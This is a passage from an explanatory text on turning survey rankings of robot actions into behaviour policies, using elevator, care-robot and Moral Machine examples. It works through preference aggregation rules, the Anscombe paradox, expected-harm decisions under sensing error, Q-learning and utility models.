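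Cronbach's alpha measures how closely several scores rise and fall together, and it increases with the number of scores. Tjomsland and colleagues report an alpha of 0.885 but don't specify whether the scores are the 15 people's ratings or the ratings of the different actions. If they are the people's ratings, 0.885 corresponds to an average correlation of only about 0.34 between any two people. If they are the ratings of the different actions, alpha doesn't measure agreement between people. Either way, individuals could have disagreed a lot despite the high alpha.

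*StARS* (Ozbey, Doğan and colleagues, 2026) used an extended version of the dataset, with judgments from 444 people who each rated about 21 scenes. Models given only the scene predicted individual ratings poorly, with a correlation of 0.31 at best. Adding information about each person, drawn from their other ratings, raised the correlation to 0.57. Much of the disagreement was therefore too predictable to be the result of careless clicking.

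These people may not all need different robots. The model includes a term for people who give everything a high score, but a generous rater and a harsh one may still prefer the same action. Part of the improvement therefore reflects differences that wouldn't change what the robot should do, and Ozbey and colleagues don't report how large that part is. In a second dataset, about how a robot moves around people, the best scene-only models reached 0.92, and personal information added only about 0.02. People may agree more about movement than about chores, although only 12 people supplied the movement ratings.

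Designers can't easily guess which situations will divide people. In *GRACE*, Doğan, Ozyurt and colleagues (2024) sorted the living-room scenes into those where ratings were similar and those where they varied, then asked evaluators to predict which group each of a sample of scenes belonged to. Counting both kinds of scene equally, nine evaluators were right 50% of the time on the original dataset, and 11 were right 45% of the time on the extended one. Guessing would give 50%, and the best computer models scored 64% and 56%. The extended dataset had only about three ratings per scene, so some of its scenes were probably sorted into the wrong group. Still, designers should ask several people about every situation, including the ones that seem obvious.

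### Who owns the robot and how urgent the problem is

People can also seem to disagree because the answer depends on something the survey left out. Robohub's *Should a care robot bring an alcoholic a drink?* (2015) reports an Open Roboethics poll with 325 responses. In one case, Emma, a 68-year-old alcoholic, tells her care robot to fetch her a drink, but her doctor has advised her to quit. In the other, Jack, who is severely obese and has had a stroke, wants junk food.

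If the patient owned the robot, more than three quarters of respondents thought it should obey the patient at least some of the time. If someone else owned it, less than half did. Almost half of those who said the robot should always obey a patient who owned it said it should never obey the patient when someone else owned it. If the survey hadn't mentioned the owner, respondents would have been divided partly because they made different guesses about who owned the robot.

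Yet when the poll asked directly whether the robot's decision should depend on its owner, respondents split evenly. Many of them may have reacted to ownership without believing that it should matter. Considering both kinds of owner may also have encouraged them to look for a difference. The designer can't choose a policy just by counting answers, because the answers to one question support obeying Emma if she paid for the robot, while the answers to the other support treating her the same whoever paid.

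In their comments, some people stressed Emma's right to do what she likes with her property, and others put her health first. A third group looked for compromises. One respondent suggested that the robot refuse once or twice and then obey, and another suggested that the patient and doctor program it together. A survey that offered only fetching the drink and refusing would miss both compromises, because neither is a midpoint between those two actions.

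Urgency seems to matter too, although the evidence is thin. For *Public Perspectives on Robot Intervention* (2026), Mital, Gnisa and colleagues set up an unsupervised exhibit in Karlsruhe, Germany, about two small humanoid robots, Pepper and NAO. Visitors chose between two actions in each of four dilemmas and wrote their thoughts on coloured notes. They left 65 notes but used the colours so inconsistently that the researchers couldn't count the choices. Many wanted Pepper to immediately stop a child running into traffic. They were more hesitant about NAO separating children who were fighting at school, and suggested that it watch, warn them or fetch an adult. These responses are consistent with people agreeing more readily in clear emergencies, but without counts we can't tell how much more.

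### What to do when opinion splits

The simplest response to disagreement is to follow the majority. This makes sense when little is at stake and the minority would merely have preferred something else. In the living-room and companionship examples, most people in the minority probably lose very little. The case for following the majority is weaker when the same group loses every time, as wheelchair users might at an elevator, and there are deeper objections to letting majorities decide.

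Another option is to pick the action that the fewest people reject. This suits a robot that meets strangers, who can't change its settings and may deal with it only once. They will forgive it more easily for not doing their favourite thing than for doing something they consider wrong. Researchers have to ask people which actions are unacceptable, and shouldn't count a blank answer as approval. But a harmless action may also be useless. Hardly anyone minds if the robot asks Annie again to take her medicine, but that doesn't help if she keeps refusing.

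The designer could instead write separate policies for different places. A country setting is easy to add, though the gain may be small. By the ratings in the table, a robot that knocks in China would score 0.23 points higher there, on a seven-point scale, than one that enters without knocking. A country setting would help more with judging outfits, where it would raise the score by 0.45 points. The setting should follow local customs rather than the robot's guess about someone's nationality from their face or accent.

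Separate policies for each user suit a home, where the robot has time to learn them. Ozbey and colleagues found that accuracy improved fastest with the first ratings they added, so users might not have to answer many questions. But the robot still needs a rule for whose policy to follow. Emma, her doctor and the relative who bought the robot may all have a claim to direct it, and a model of Emma's preferences won't show whose claim should take priority.

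Finally, the robot can ask. This works best when the person is present, has time to answer and knows something the robot doesn't, such as whether they are in a hurry. It works badly in an emergency such as a fire, when even knocking on the bathroom door, which is a way of asking, takes time that the owner may not have.

Questions are also a nuisance, so the robot needs some way to decide when one is worthwhile. *Open-Ended Goal Inference through Actions and Language for Human-Robot Collaboration* (2025) describes a robot that estimates the probability *p* of each goal a person might have and calculates its uncertainty as

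*H* = −Σ *p* log *p*

The robot asks only if *H*, the entropy of its probabilities for the possible actions, is greater than the penalty for interrupting. A designer could use survey shares as the starting probabilities. An 80–20 split between two actions gives *H* = 0.72 bits, and a 60–40 split gives 0.97 bits. If the designer sets the penalty at 0.8 bits, the robot asks only for the 60–40 split.

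First choices in the survey by Xu and colleagues had an average uncertainty of 1.77 bits, so a companion robot with that threshold would ask in a great many situations, which would be very annoying. Most of the time it wouldn't need to ask, because people accept several actions besides their favourite. It would be better to ask only when many people reject each other's first choices. Doğan and colleagues similarly use a language model's prediction for scenes where they expect agreement and human explanations for the rest. A network that used these explanations to correct the language model's predictions reached a correlation of 0.57 with human ratings, against 0.47 for a similar network without them. But a robot that can barely tell which scenes are divisive will often ask at the wrong moment.

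What the robot should ask depends on why it is unsure. *Vision* (2026), a paper about assistants that act without being told to, suggests that an assistant that knows only what most people like should ask a general question, such as whether the user usually wants the blinds closed when the sun reaches the desk. If it knows the user's habits but can't interpret the current situation, it should ask a narrower question, such as whether the user is using the screen. If a sensor is briefly unreliable, the assistant may do better to wait. When there are several users, the paper recommends keeping each person's preference separate from the method for reconciling them, so that a missing opinion isn't mistaken for a disagreement.

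A robot's clarifying question can also give the wrong impression. According to *Enabling Morally Sensitive Robotic Clarification Requests* (2020), it implies that the robot will carry out at least one version of the request. After watching a robot ask for clarification of a morally dubious command, people were more likely to think that it considered the act permissible. A robot that isn't going to serve Emma alcohol therefore shouldn't ask whether she wants red or white wine.

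If two people give different answers, the robot needs a way to weigh them. *Multi-User Personalisation in Human-Robot Interaction* (Civit, Andriella and colleagues, 2025) proposes one for a caregiver and the person in their care. Each reason for or against an action has a strength between 0 and 1. The robot adds the strengths of the reasons for the action and subtracts the strengths of those against it to get *E*. It then moves the action's starting score towards 1 if *E* is positive, or towards 0 if negative, by *E*²/(1 + *E*²) of the remaining distance.

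Suppose that bringing Emma a drink starts with a score of 0.5, her wish for it has a strength of 0.8 and her doctor's advice against it has a strength of 0.6. *E* is then 0.8 − 0.6 = 0.2, and the score rises to 0.52. If the robot has also seen her drinking that morning, and this counts against the drink with a strength of 0.5, *E* falls to −0.3 and the score to 0.46. Emma and her doctor can see what changed the result. But somebody had to choose the strengths of her wish and the doctor's advice, and the poll suggests that people would choose differently depending on who owns the robot.

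## Turning the table of actions into robot behaviour

Once the designer has chosen an action for every situation, the policy is a table that a robot can read almost instantly. It is harder to determine which row applies and to make sure that its action is safe at that moment.

### From sensing to acting

Suppose a robot with an urgent package reaches the elevator and the doors open on someone inside. It goes through these steps:

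1. Sense the conditions. The urgency comes from the delivery order, and the cameras show where the person is and whether they have a box or a wheelchair.
2. Identify the situation by combining these readings.
3. Look up the action for that situation.
4. Check that the action is safe and feasible.
5. Carry it out.
6. If no situation fits, or the check fails, use a fallback.

The robot has to keep repeating the early steps while it acts, because the person may walk off or the doors may close. It should also wait until several camera frames give the same result before changing its action. Otherwise, if a box looks like a wheelchair in every third frame, the robot could start a question, break off to yield and then start the question again.

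The check in step 4 can be a separate program. *An architecture for ethical robots* (Vanderelst and Winfield, 2016) proposes an "ethical layer" that examines what the robot is about to do. It generates alternatives, predicts the outcome of each, scores the outcomes against a set of rules, and overrides the robot's controller if one alternative is clearly better. Engineers can test this layer separately, give it different rules for different places, and read its records after an accident.

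Vanderelst and Winfield tested such a check on two small humanoid robots, one of which stood in for a person. In one experiment, the person walked towards a dangerous spot. About once a second, the other robot predicted the person's path as a straight line and considered five places it could go, three of them on that path. It scored each place from 0 to 1 by how far from the danger the person would end up. It changed course only if the best and worst scores differed by more than 0.2, so that small differences wouldn't interrupt it. The robot intercepted the person, even when it had orders to go elsewhere, and then carried out its orders. An overhead tracking system supplied everyone's position, and the stand-in walked less than half as fast as the robot. The experiments show that the check can work when the robot knows where everyone is, but not that a robot could detect the danger itself.

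A simpler check could be enough for a delivery robot. If the action in the table is to yield but someone is standing right behind the robot, it can say "Go ahead" without rolling backwards. If the check rules out an action, the robot can try the one respondents ranked next, so the designer should store the whole group ranking and not just the top action.

The fallback matters most when the robot meets something the survey didn't describe. In the elevator pilot, the PR2 always used the surveyed situation closest to its surroundings, according to Robohub. But the closest situation may be a poor match. If someone has collapsed on the elevator floor, the nearest row might be "empty-handed person inside", and the robot would ask them whether they were in a hurry. The designer should set a minimum match quality and have the robot ignore the table when no situation meets it.

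When the robot doesn't know which situation it is in, it needs a fallback action that people would tolerate in nearly all of them. Standing still may not qualify, because respondents in the pilot considered it the worst action for an urgent delivery. Suppose at least 70% of respondents accept yielding in every situation, while 90% accept dialogue in most situations but only 40% in one. Yielding is then the safer fallback. The robot should also call a human and save a record of the encounter, which the designer can turn into a new survey question.

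### When the robot misreads the situation

Suppose the robot identifies urgency correctly 90% of the time, the person's location 95% and the kind of person 80%. If the errors are independent, all three readings are right

0.90 × 0.95 × 0.80 = 68.4%

of the time. The robot is therefore in the wrong row of the table in almost a third of its encounters. But a policy that depends on urgency alone, as the pilot's did, needs only the first reading, so the robot picks the intended action 90% of the time. If the policy also distinguishes wheelchair users, the robot needs two correct readings, which it gets 72% of the time. A distinction that respondents barely care about may cost more in mistakes than it gains.

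The errors probably aren't independent, because a crowd or poor light can spoil several readings at once. The chance that all three are right must still be between 65%, if the errors never coincide, and 80%, if they overlap as much as possible.

Accuracy can also hide the errors that matter most. If 2% of the people at the elevator use a wheelchair, a program that never reports a wheelchair is right 98% of the time but misses every wheelchair user.

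A better method is to weigh each possible error by the harm it would do. Let P(*s* | *x*) be the probability of situation *s* given the sensor readings *x*, and let *h*(*s*, *a*) be the harm of taking action *a* in that situation. The expected harm of an action is

H(*a*) = Σₛ P(*s* | *x*) *h*(*s*, *a*)

and the robot takes the action with the lowest total. Here is an invented case with an urgent package and someone inside the elevator. The robot thinks there is an 80% chance that the person has a heavy box and a 20% chance that they are in a wheelchair.

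| Action | Harm if it is a box | Harm if it is a wheelchair | Expected harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ask the person to leave | 0 | 10 | 2.0 |
| Yield | 1 | 0 | 0.8 |
| Open a dialogue | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

A robot that only looked up the most likely situation would ask the person to leave, which has the highest expected harm. Dialogue has the lowest expected harm, although it isn't the best action for either kind of person. With these numbers, dialogue is the best choice when the probability of a wheelchair is between 5% and 50%.

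Rankings don't supply the harm figures. The designer could use the share of respondents who marked an action unacceptable, but this treats a mild objection the same as a severe one. It would be better to ask wheelchair users how bad each mistake would be for them.

### Looking up actions or learning them

The pilot's researchers trained a learning algorithm on their table instead of copying it, and it is worth seeing what this could add.

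A common method, Q-learning, keeps an estimate Q(*s*, *a*) of how good each action is in each situation. After every try, it moves the estimate towards the result:

Q(*s*, *a*) ← Q(*s*, *a*) + *k*[*r*(*s*, *a*) + γ maxₐ′ Q(*s*′, *a*′) − Q(*s*, *a*)]

Here *r*(*s*, *a*) is the reward, *k* is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how far the estimate moves, and *s*′ is the situation that follows. The factor γ, also between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count. If the encounter ends after one action, no situation follows and the update becomes

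Q(*s*, *a*) ← Q(*s*, *a*) + *k*[*r*(*s*, *a*) − Q(*s*, *a*)]

Each update multiplies the gap between the estimate and the reward by 1 − *k*. Starting from zero, the estimate after *n* tries is therefore

Qₙ = *r*[1 − (1 − *k*)ⁿ]

With *k* = 0.5 and *r* = 1, it goes 0.5, 0.75, 0.875 and so on towards 1.

The estimates thus end up equal to the rewards the designer entered, so if respondents have ranked every situation, learning merely reproduces the table. The pilot had 12 × 4 = 48 pairs of situation and action, so the algorithm needed at least 48 tries to test them all, whereas copying the table needs none. The algorithm can also rank actions wrongly while it is learning. If dialogue earns 1 and yielding earns 0.8, one try at dialogue gives an estimate of 0.5 and two tries at yielding give 0.6, so the algorithm temporarily ranks yielding higher.

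A program that skips the table and learns from individual rankings still needs an aggregation rule. Suppose that on each try, the program picks a respondent at random and rewards the action with its Borda points from that person's ranking. If *k* is 1/*n* on the *n*th try, the estimate is the average of the rewards so far. With enough tries, it approaches the action's average Borda score, and the robot learns the Borda winner. If the program rewards only first places, the robot learns the plurality winner. Halpern and colleagues describe how, in language models, the effect of the learned scores also depends on how the model behaved before this training. The same could apply to a robot that starts with a pre-trained policy.

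Learning helps when situations share features. The program can give every condition a weight and add the weights up instead of storing a separate value for each situation. A reward for one urgent delivery then changes the estimates for all urgent deliveries. With six conditions of three levels each, an action needs 13 weights instead of 729 separate values. The robot can also estimate what people would want in situations nobody ranked. But these estimates can contradict rankings the designer already has if a condition matters only in combination with another. The designer can prevent this by using the table where it has an entry and the weights elsewhere.

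Learning also helps when an action has later consequences. For example, a robot delivering routine mail might meet a new person each time it tries to take a busy elevator. The survey favours yielding, so the robot could yield all morning and deliver nothing. The full update can account for the delivery, but the result depends on how the designer turns the survey into rewards.

Suppose yielding earns 1 and leaves the robot waiting for the next person. Opening a dialogue earns 0.8 and, half the time, gets the robot upstairs, where it earns 5 for the delivery. With a discount factor of γ = 0.9, always yielding is worth 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10, and always opening a dialogue is worth (0.8 + 0.5 × 5)/(1 − 0.5 × 0.9) = 6. The robot therefore learns to keep yielding at the elevator. If the designer subtracts 1 from both survey rewards, yielding earns 0 and dialogue earns −0.2. Always yielding is then worth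 0 and always opening a dialogue is worth about 4.2, so the robot learns to open a dialogue.

In a one-step decision, subtracting the same amount from both rewards would not change the robot's choice. The designer can't tell from the survey which version is right, because respondents compared the actions only with one another, not with a delivered package.

### Why the best action in each situation may make a bad policy

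Even without later consequences, choosing the most popular action in each situation can produce a policy that most people dislike. Suppose five people judge whether the robot should yield (Y) or go (G) in three situations:

| Person | Situation 1 | Situation 2 | Situation 3 | Agrees with always yielding in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Y | G | G | 1 of 3 |
| B | G | Y | G | 1 of 3 |
| C | G | G | Y | 1 of 3 |
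| D | Y | Y | Y | 3 of 3 |
| E | Y | Y | Y | 3 of 3 |

In each situation, three of the five people want the robot to yield, so the policy is to always yield. But A, B and C, who form a majority, each disagree with that policy in two of the three situations. *The Price of Majority Support* (2022) traces this problem, the Anscombe paradox, to the philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe. *Condorcet Winners and Anscombe's Paradox Under Weighted Binary Voting* (Baharav, Constantinescu and Wattenhofer, 2025) uses the same pattern of votes and points out that the opposite policy would win a direct vote. Here, always going would beat always yielding by three to two.

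This doesn't show that the robot should always go. Always yielding matches nine of the 15 individual judgments, and always going matches six. A compromise, yielding in the first two situations and going in the third, matches eight. Four of the five people agree with it in most situations, but C disagrees with it every time. The compromise would lose a vote to always yielding by three to two. It would beat always going by two to one, with A and B indifferent. The majorities form a circle again, this time among whole policies. Baharav and colleagues prove that if people judge policies by how many situations they agree with, only the policy that follows the majority in each situation can avoid losing a vote to another policy. When that policy loses, as it does here, every policy loses to some other.

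The paradox can't occur if the majorities average at least three quarters, but in the example they are only 60%. *Computing the Best Policy That Survives a Vote* (2023) cites a result that it also can't occur if every two people disagree in fewer than about 41% of situations. When neither condition holds, according to Baharav and colleagues, there is still always a policy that keeps the majority's choice in more than half the situations and doesn't lose to its opposite, and a computer can find one quickly.

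Before looking for a compromise, the designer should weight the situations by how often they occur. If Situation 1 accounts for 80% of encounters, a robot that always yields does what A wants in most of them, and only B and C are dissatisfied. The problem also matters more for staff, who experience the whole policy, than for a visitor who meets the robot once.

Another problem is that the same people can lose every time. Suppose three people always want the robot to go and two always want it to yield. Majority voting makes it go in all three situations. *Proportional Aggregation of Preferences for Sequential Decision Making* (Chandak, Goel and Peters, 2023) studies rules that give such a minority a share of the decisions. One rule, proportional approval voting, gives a policy points for each person: 1 for the first decision they agree with, 1/2 for the second, 1/3 for the third and so on.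 Always going scores 3 × (1 + 1/2 + 1/3) = 5.5. Going twice and yielding once scores 3 × 1.5 + 2 × 1 = 6.5, the highest possible score. Each situation still has a fixed action, so people can predict what the robot will do.

The same rule doesn't remove the Anscombe paradox. For A to E, always yielding still scores highest, at about 6.7, because A, B and C don't all want the same thing.

Chandak and colleagues also tested whether a single model trained on everyone's answers would give minorities a fair share. They used Moral Machine answers to train one model for each of 197 countries, plus a combined model with equal numbers of answers from each country. The combined model made the same choice as a simple popular vote among the country models in 84% of 100 rounds. The proportional rules spread satisfaction much more evenly. The researchers had picked options because they divided the countries,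 so the difference would probably be smaller in ordinary cases. Still, training on a mixed group may not produce a compromise between its members.

### Combining preferences over whole policies

When actions have later consequences, people's preferences about one situation may depend on what the robot does in others. *Policy Aggregation* (Alamdari, Ebadian and Procaccia, 2024) therefore combines preferences over complete policies. Each person *i* has a reward function R*ᵢ*(*s*, *a*) for action *a* in situation *s*, and the probabilities of one situation leading to another are the same for everyone.

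The simplest method is to add up everyone's rewards and find the policy with the highest total. Alamdari and colleagues object that the result depends on arbitrary units. Suppose one person gives yielding 1 point and going 0, while another gives yielding 0 and going 0.8. Yielding wins by 1 to 0.8. If the second person's numbers double, going wins by 1.6 to 1, although neither person has changed their mind. Watching how people act can't show which numbers are right, because the original and doubled numbers fit the same behaviour.

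Alamdari and colleagues use ranks instead. A policy's rank for a person is the share of all possible policies that the person likes no better. A robot can choose at random between actions with any probabilities, so there are infinitely many policies and the researchers can't count them. They describe each policy by how often the robot would take each action in each situation, written *d*(*s*, *a*). Person *i*'s average reward is Σ *d*(*s*, *a*)R*ᵢ*(*s*, *a*). All the possible values of *d* together form a many-sided solid, and the rank is the fraction of its volume where the person's reward is no higher than under the policy being ranked. The Borda version picks the policy with the highest total rank across people. Another rule, max-quantile, makes the lowest rank any person gives the policy as high as possible.

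With one situation and two actions, a policy that yields with probability *p* has rank *p* for people who want the robot to yield and 1 − *p* for people who want it to go. If three people want it to yield and two want it to go, the Borda total is 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*) = 2 + *p*, which is highest at *p* = 1, so the robot always yields. Max-quantile chooses *p* = 0.5, so the robot yields half the time. It would do the same if 99 people out of 100 wanted the robot to yield, which seems to give the one person far too much weight.

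Alamdari and colleagues prove that there is always a policy that everyone ranks at least as high as about 37% of the alternatives. They also simulated an inspector who can check only one of five warehouses at a time, on behalf of people who care about different warehouses. The table shows how unequal people's results were, where 0 means perfectly equal:

| Rule | Five people, one warehouse each | Ten people, random sets of warehouses |
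|---|---|---|
| Highest total reward | 0.44 | 0.20 |
| Highest reward for the worst-off | 0.29 | 0.21 |
| Borda | 0.02 | 0.10 |
| Max-quantile | 0.02 | 0.06 |

The comparison favours the rank-based rules. The researchers gave people penalties on randomly different scales, then put everyone on the same scale to judge the results. This is a fair test if the differences between the original scales are meaningless. But if one person is a wheelchair user who would be stranded and another would be two minutes late for lunch, the difference in scale is real, and using only ranks discards it.

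Later researchers have tried other solutions. *Preference Elicitation for Policy Optimization and Application to Aligning Heart Transplantation* (2026) describes each person's preferences as a list of weights, rescales every list to the same overall length and averages them. This stops people from gaining influence by using bigger numbers, but it assumes that everyone cares equally strongly overall. *Procedural Fairness in Multi-Agent Bandits* (2026) treats having a share in the decision as valuable, regardless of the reward it brings, which fits the argument that the people affected deserve a say.

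Fairness also depends on the period the designer considers. *Navigating the Social Welfare Frontier* (2025) distinguishes between scoring each run of a policy and scoring its average results. Suppose a robot randomly favours either staff or visitors each day, giving the favoured group 9 points and the other 1. If the score is the worse-off group's points, each day scores 1, but the long-run average scores 5 because both groups average 5 over time. The average is a reasonable measure for staff, who are there every day, but not for someone who visits once.

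Sometimes no table of situations and actions is good enough, because the robot also needs to remember what it has already done. *Social Welfare under Heterogeneous Time Preferences* (2026) shows that this can happen even when a robot acts for just two people who have identical rewards but differ in how much they value the future.

These methods typically need each person's preferences as numbers, and the ones for longer tasks also need a model of how one situation leads to another. An elevator survey collects neither. It takes less work to simulate a week of the robot following the finished table, tell respondents how often it yielded and how long packages waited, and ask whether they would accept that policy as a whole.

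## Situations nobody was asked about

The robot will eventually meet someone no scenario described, such as a visitor on crutches. Its designer can run another survey, but new cases will keep coming up, so the policy needs to use the existing answers to predict what people would have said.

### The nearest surveyed situation

The elevator pilot's PR2 used whichever surveyed situation most closely matched its surroundings. This is easy to program, but the designer has to define what counts as a close match, and that definition can decide what the robot does.

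Suppose respondents wanted the robot to open a dialogue with an empty-handed person and yield to a wheelchair user, but weren't asked about someone on crutches. If the designer compares people by the floor space they need, say 0.4 square metres when empty-handed, 0.6 on crutches and 0.9 in a wheelchair, the person on crutches is closer to the empty-handed person, so the robot opens a dialogue. If the designer instead compares people by whether they can easily take the stairs, the person on crutches is closer to the wheelchair user, so the robot yields, even though the survey answers are the same.

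When the conditions are categories, a simple distance between situations *s* and *t* is

*d*(*s*, *t*) = Σⱼ *w*ⱼ [*s*ⱼ ≠ *t*ⱼ]

where the bracket is 1 if the situations differ in condition *j* and 0 otherwise, and *w*ⱼ is the weight of that condition. Suppose nobody ranked an urgent delivery with a person inside the elevator holding a heavy box. The designer has answers for an urgent delivery with the same person waiting outside, where dialogue won, and for a routine delivery with the person inside, where yielding won. Each differs from the new situation in one condition, so equal weights give a tie.

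A designer can estimate the weights from the answers. In the pilot, changing the urgency changed the winner in all six matched pairs of situations, and changing the person or their position never did, so urgency should get most of the weight and the robot should open a dialogue. Combining the rankings from several nearby situations also helps, because the winner in any one of them may be due to chance. But a designer who is already measuring how much each condition matters may as well use those measurements to predict the answers directly.

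### A score that each condition shifts

A *utility model* gives each action a score and predicts that people will mostly prefer actions with higher scores. In the simplest version, each condition shifts an action's score by a fixed amount, whatever the other conditions are:

μ(*a*, *s*) = α(*a*) + Σⱼ β(*a*, *s*ⱼ)

Here α(*a*) is the score of action *a* in a reference situation, such as a routine delivery with an empty-handed person waiting, and β(*a*, *s*ⱼ) is the change in that score when condition *j* has the level *s*ⱼ instead of its reference level.

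Only the differences between scores matter, so the designer can fix yielding at 0 everywhere. That leaves three scores for each of the twelve elevator situations, or 36 free values. The model instead gives each of the three remaining actions a starting score, one shift for urgency, two for the kind of person and one for their position, which makes 3 × 5 = 15 parameters. The reduction grows quickly with the number of conditions. With six conditions of three levels each, an action needs 1 + 6 × 2 = 13 parameters, so four actions, with one fixed at 0, need 39 parameters instead of 3 × 729 = 2,187 free values.

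People in the same situation give different answers, so the model adds random variation to each score and ranks the actions by the results. Noothigattu and colleagues describe two standard ways to do this:

- In the Thurstone–Mosteller model, the variation is normal with variance 1/2 and independent for each action. The difference between two actions then has variance 1, and the probability that someone prefers *a* to *b* is Φ(μ(*a*) − μ(*b*)), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution.
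- In the Plackett–Luce model, the variation follows a Gumbel distribution, which is slightly lopsided. With the usual scale, the probability that someone ranks *a* first is exp(μ(*a*)) / Σ exp(μ(*b*)), summed over all the actions on the list. The same formula, applied to the actions that remain, gives second place and so on. With only two actions this is the Bradley–Terry model.

For example, suppose dialogue scores −1.0 in the reference situation, and urgency adds 1.6, a wheelchair subtracts 0.4 and being inside adds 0.1. For an urgent delivery with a wheelchair user inside, the score is −1.0 + 1.6 − 0.4 + 0.1 = 0.3. The Plackett–Luce model then predicts that 57% of people would prefer dialogue to yielding, even if nobody was asked about that situation.

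The model goes wrong when conditions interact. Perhaps a wheelchair matters only if the person is already inside, because that is when the robot's question might make them feel they should get out. The table gives invented scores for dialogue during an urgent delivery, with yielding at 0:

| Person | Position | Actual score | Model's score, all four surveyed | Model's score, last row not surveyed |
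|---|---|---|---|---|
| Empty-handed | waiting | 1.0 | 1.3 | 1.0 |
| Empty-handed | inside | 1.0 | 0.7 | 1.0 |
| Wheelchair | waiting | 1.0 | 0.7 | 1.0 |
| Wheelchair | inside | −0.2 | 0.1 | 1.0 |

Most people would rather the robot yielded to the wheelchair user inside. Even when fitted to answers about all four situations, a least-squares model spreads the wheelchair user's objection over the other situations and still chooses dialogue in the last one. Without answers about the last situation, the model predicts that 73% of people prefer dialogue there, but only 45% do.

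The designer can add a separate shift for each combination of person and position, which takes six more parameters in the elevator design. With six three-level conditions, shifts for every pair of conditions take 180 more, for a total of 219, still far below 2,187. But the model can learn what is special about a combination only if the survey includes it.

### One model for each of 1.3 million people

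Noothigattu and colleagues applied the idea to driverless cars with failed brakes, where the number of possible accidents is unlimited. They used the 18 million Moral Machine comparisons, in which visitors chose which of two groups the car should spare, in sessions of 13 dilemmas. The researchers described an outcome *x* with 23 numbers: whether the victims were passengers or pedestrians, whether they were crossing legally, how many there were in total, and how many belonged to each of 20 types, such as girls, female doctors and dogs.

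Each visitor *i* got a separate Thurstone–Mosteller model with a list of 23 weights, **β**ᵢ, and an outcome's score was the weighted sum μ(*x*) = **β**ᵢ · *x*. If the visitor chose outcome *X*ⱼ over *Z*ⱼ in the *j*th dilemma, the best weights are those that make the visitor's actual choices most probable, which means maximising

Σⱼ log Φ(**β**ᵢ · (*X*ⱼ − *Z*ⱼ))

This function has no false peaks, so a computer can find its maximum efficiently.

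To get one model for everybody, the researchers averaged the weights:

**β̄** = (1/*N*) Σᵢ **β**ᵢ

They did this in advance, because a car with failed brakes can't evaluate over a million models. When the car faces a set of outcomes, it calculates **β̄** · *x* for each and picks the outcome with the highest value. The elevator model works the same way if the designer treats "dialogue during an urgent delivery" and the other parameters as features and gives each one a weight.

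The individual models are the weakest part. Each visitor answered about 14 comparisons, fewer than the 23 weights in a model. A model can therefore usually reproduce all of a visitor's choices, and increasing the size of its weights always makes those choices more probable under the model. The size of the weights then depends on when the fitting stops, and it affects how much that visitor counts in the average. Noothigattu and colleagues acknowledge that 14 comparisons may be too few and point to later work that assumes individual weights come from a common distribution, so that everyone's answers help to estimate each person's model. That approach predicted people's choices better. A designer with 400 respondents and twelve rankings from each should use it too.

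### Why every voting rule then agrees

The car compares scores in the fourth step instead of holding the intended vote, and a theorem justifies this. If the rankings come from a single Thurstone–Mosteller or Plackett–Luce model, the option with the highest modal utility (its most likely score, μ) is always among the winners under any voting rule that is anonymous, neutral and monotonic. An anonymous rule ignores who gave which ranking, a neutral rule treats all the options alike, and a monotonic rule never makes an option lose ground because people ranked it higher. Plurality, Borda and Copeland's rule all meet these conditions.

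A small Plackett–Luce example shows why. Let exp(μ) be 5 for dialogue (D), 3 for yielding (Y) and 2 for insisting on the elevator (I). The six rankings then have these shares:

| Dialogue above yielding | Share | Same ranking with the two swapped | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| D > Y > I | 30.0% | Y > D > I | 21.4% |
| D > I > Y | 20.0% | Y > I > D | 8.6% |
| I > D > Y | 12.5% | I > Y > D | 7.5% |

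Every ranking on the left is more common than its partner on the right. If a rule picked yielding and rejected dialogue, we could swap the two in the surplus rankings on the left. A monotonic rule would still have to reject dialogue, since the swaps only move it down. But the result is the original profile with the two names exchanged, so a neutral rule would have to pick dialogue. Therefore no rule that is both monotonic and neutral can pick yielding and reject dialogue in the original profile.

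Real rankings don't have to pair up so neatly. In Profile 1 from the section on aggregation rules, eight people ranked insisting first and dialogue second, and another seven ranked dialogue second and insisting last. Nobody gave either ranking with the two actions swapped, so neither action dominates the other. Plurality picks insisting, while Borda picks dialogue.

If the designer fits a Bradley–Terry model to the pairwise choices in that profile and uses its scores to generate rankings, all the rules choose dialogue. But the model predicts that about 14% of people would rank insisting first, when 40% actually did. The rules give the same result because the designer has replaced a group that was sharply divided over insisting with an imaginary one whose members vary around a single set of scores. Fioravanti and colleagues similarly find that many rules agree on rankings generated by suitable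 models, but that majority preferences can form a cycle when rankings are unrestricted.

Averaging the individual models can also hide opposing groups. Suppose 60% of respondents have a score difference of 1.5 in favour of dialogue and 40% have a difference of 3 in favour of yielding. The average is 0.6 × 1.5 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.3, so the summary model favours yielding and predicts that 62% of people prefer it, whereas the individual models predict that 56% prefer dialogue. The minority's preference prevails because its scores are larger, but in this model a large score may only mean that someone answered consistently. If the two groups were the same size and had equal and opposite score differences, the average would be zero, the same as for a population with no opinion.

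Noothigattu and colleagues suggest summarising voters with a small number of models instead of one. This would keep groups of voters distinct, but the theorem would no longer apply, and the designer would have to choose an aggregation rule again. Those drawbacks seem acceptable when wheelchair users might be one of the groups.

### What the accuracy tests measured

Noothigattu and colleagues tested the learning step on simulated voters, whose true weights they knew, and the averaging step on both simulated and real data. Each figure below is the share of test cases in which two methods picked the same winner:

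| What they compared | Conditions | Same winner |
|---|---|---|
| Learned and true weights | 30 comparisons per voter, 10 features | 84.3% |
| Learned and true weights | 100 comparisons per voter, 10 features | 92.4% |
| Learned and true weights | 30 comparisons per voter, 20 features | 74.6% |
| Average and individual models, simulated | 10 features, largest group of voters | 93.9% |
| Average and individual models, Moral Machine | 2 outcomes to choose from | 98.2% |
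| Average and individual models, Moral Machine | 10 outcomes to choose from | 95.1% |

The Moral Machine results compare the average with the individual models, not with people. If the models misrepresent the visitors, the average can match the models 98% of the time and still be wrong about the visitors. The researchers say they couldn't check the learning step on these data because nobody knows what 1.3 million people would choose together, but they could have hidden a few of each visitor's answers and tried to predict them. The simulated voters were also an easy case because their weights all varied around one average, with no opposed groups.

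A related project is more encouraging for a robot that works in one building. 412 Food Rescue, a Pittsburgh nonprofit, wanted to decide which organisations should receive donated food. A few dozen donors, recipients, volunteers and employees compared pairs of options, with many of them judging up to 100 pairs. Models of each participant predicted that person's choices with roughly 90% accuracy.

### The kidney-exchange weights

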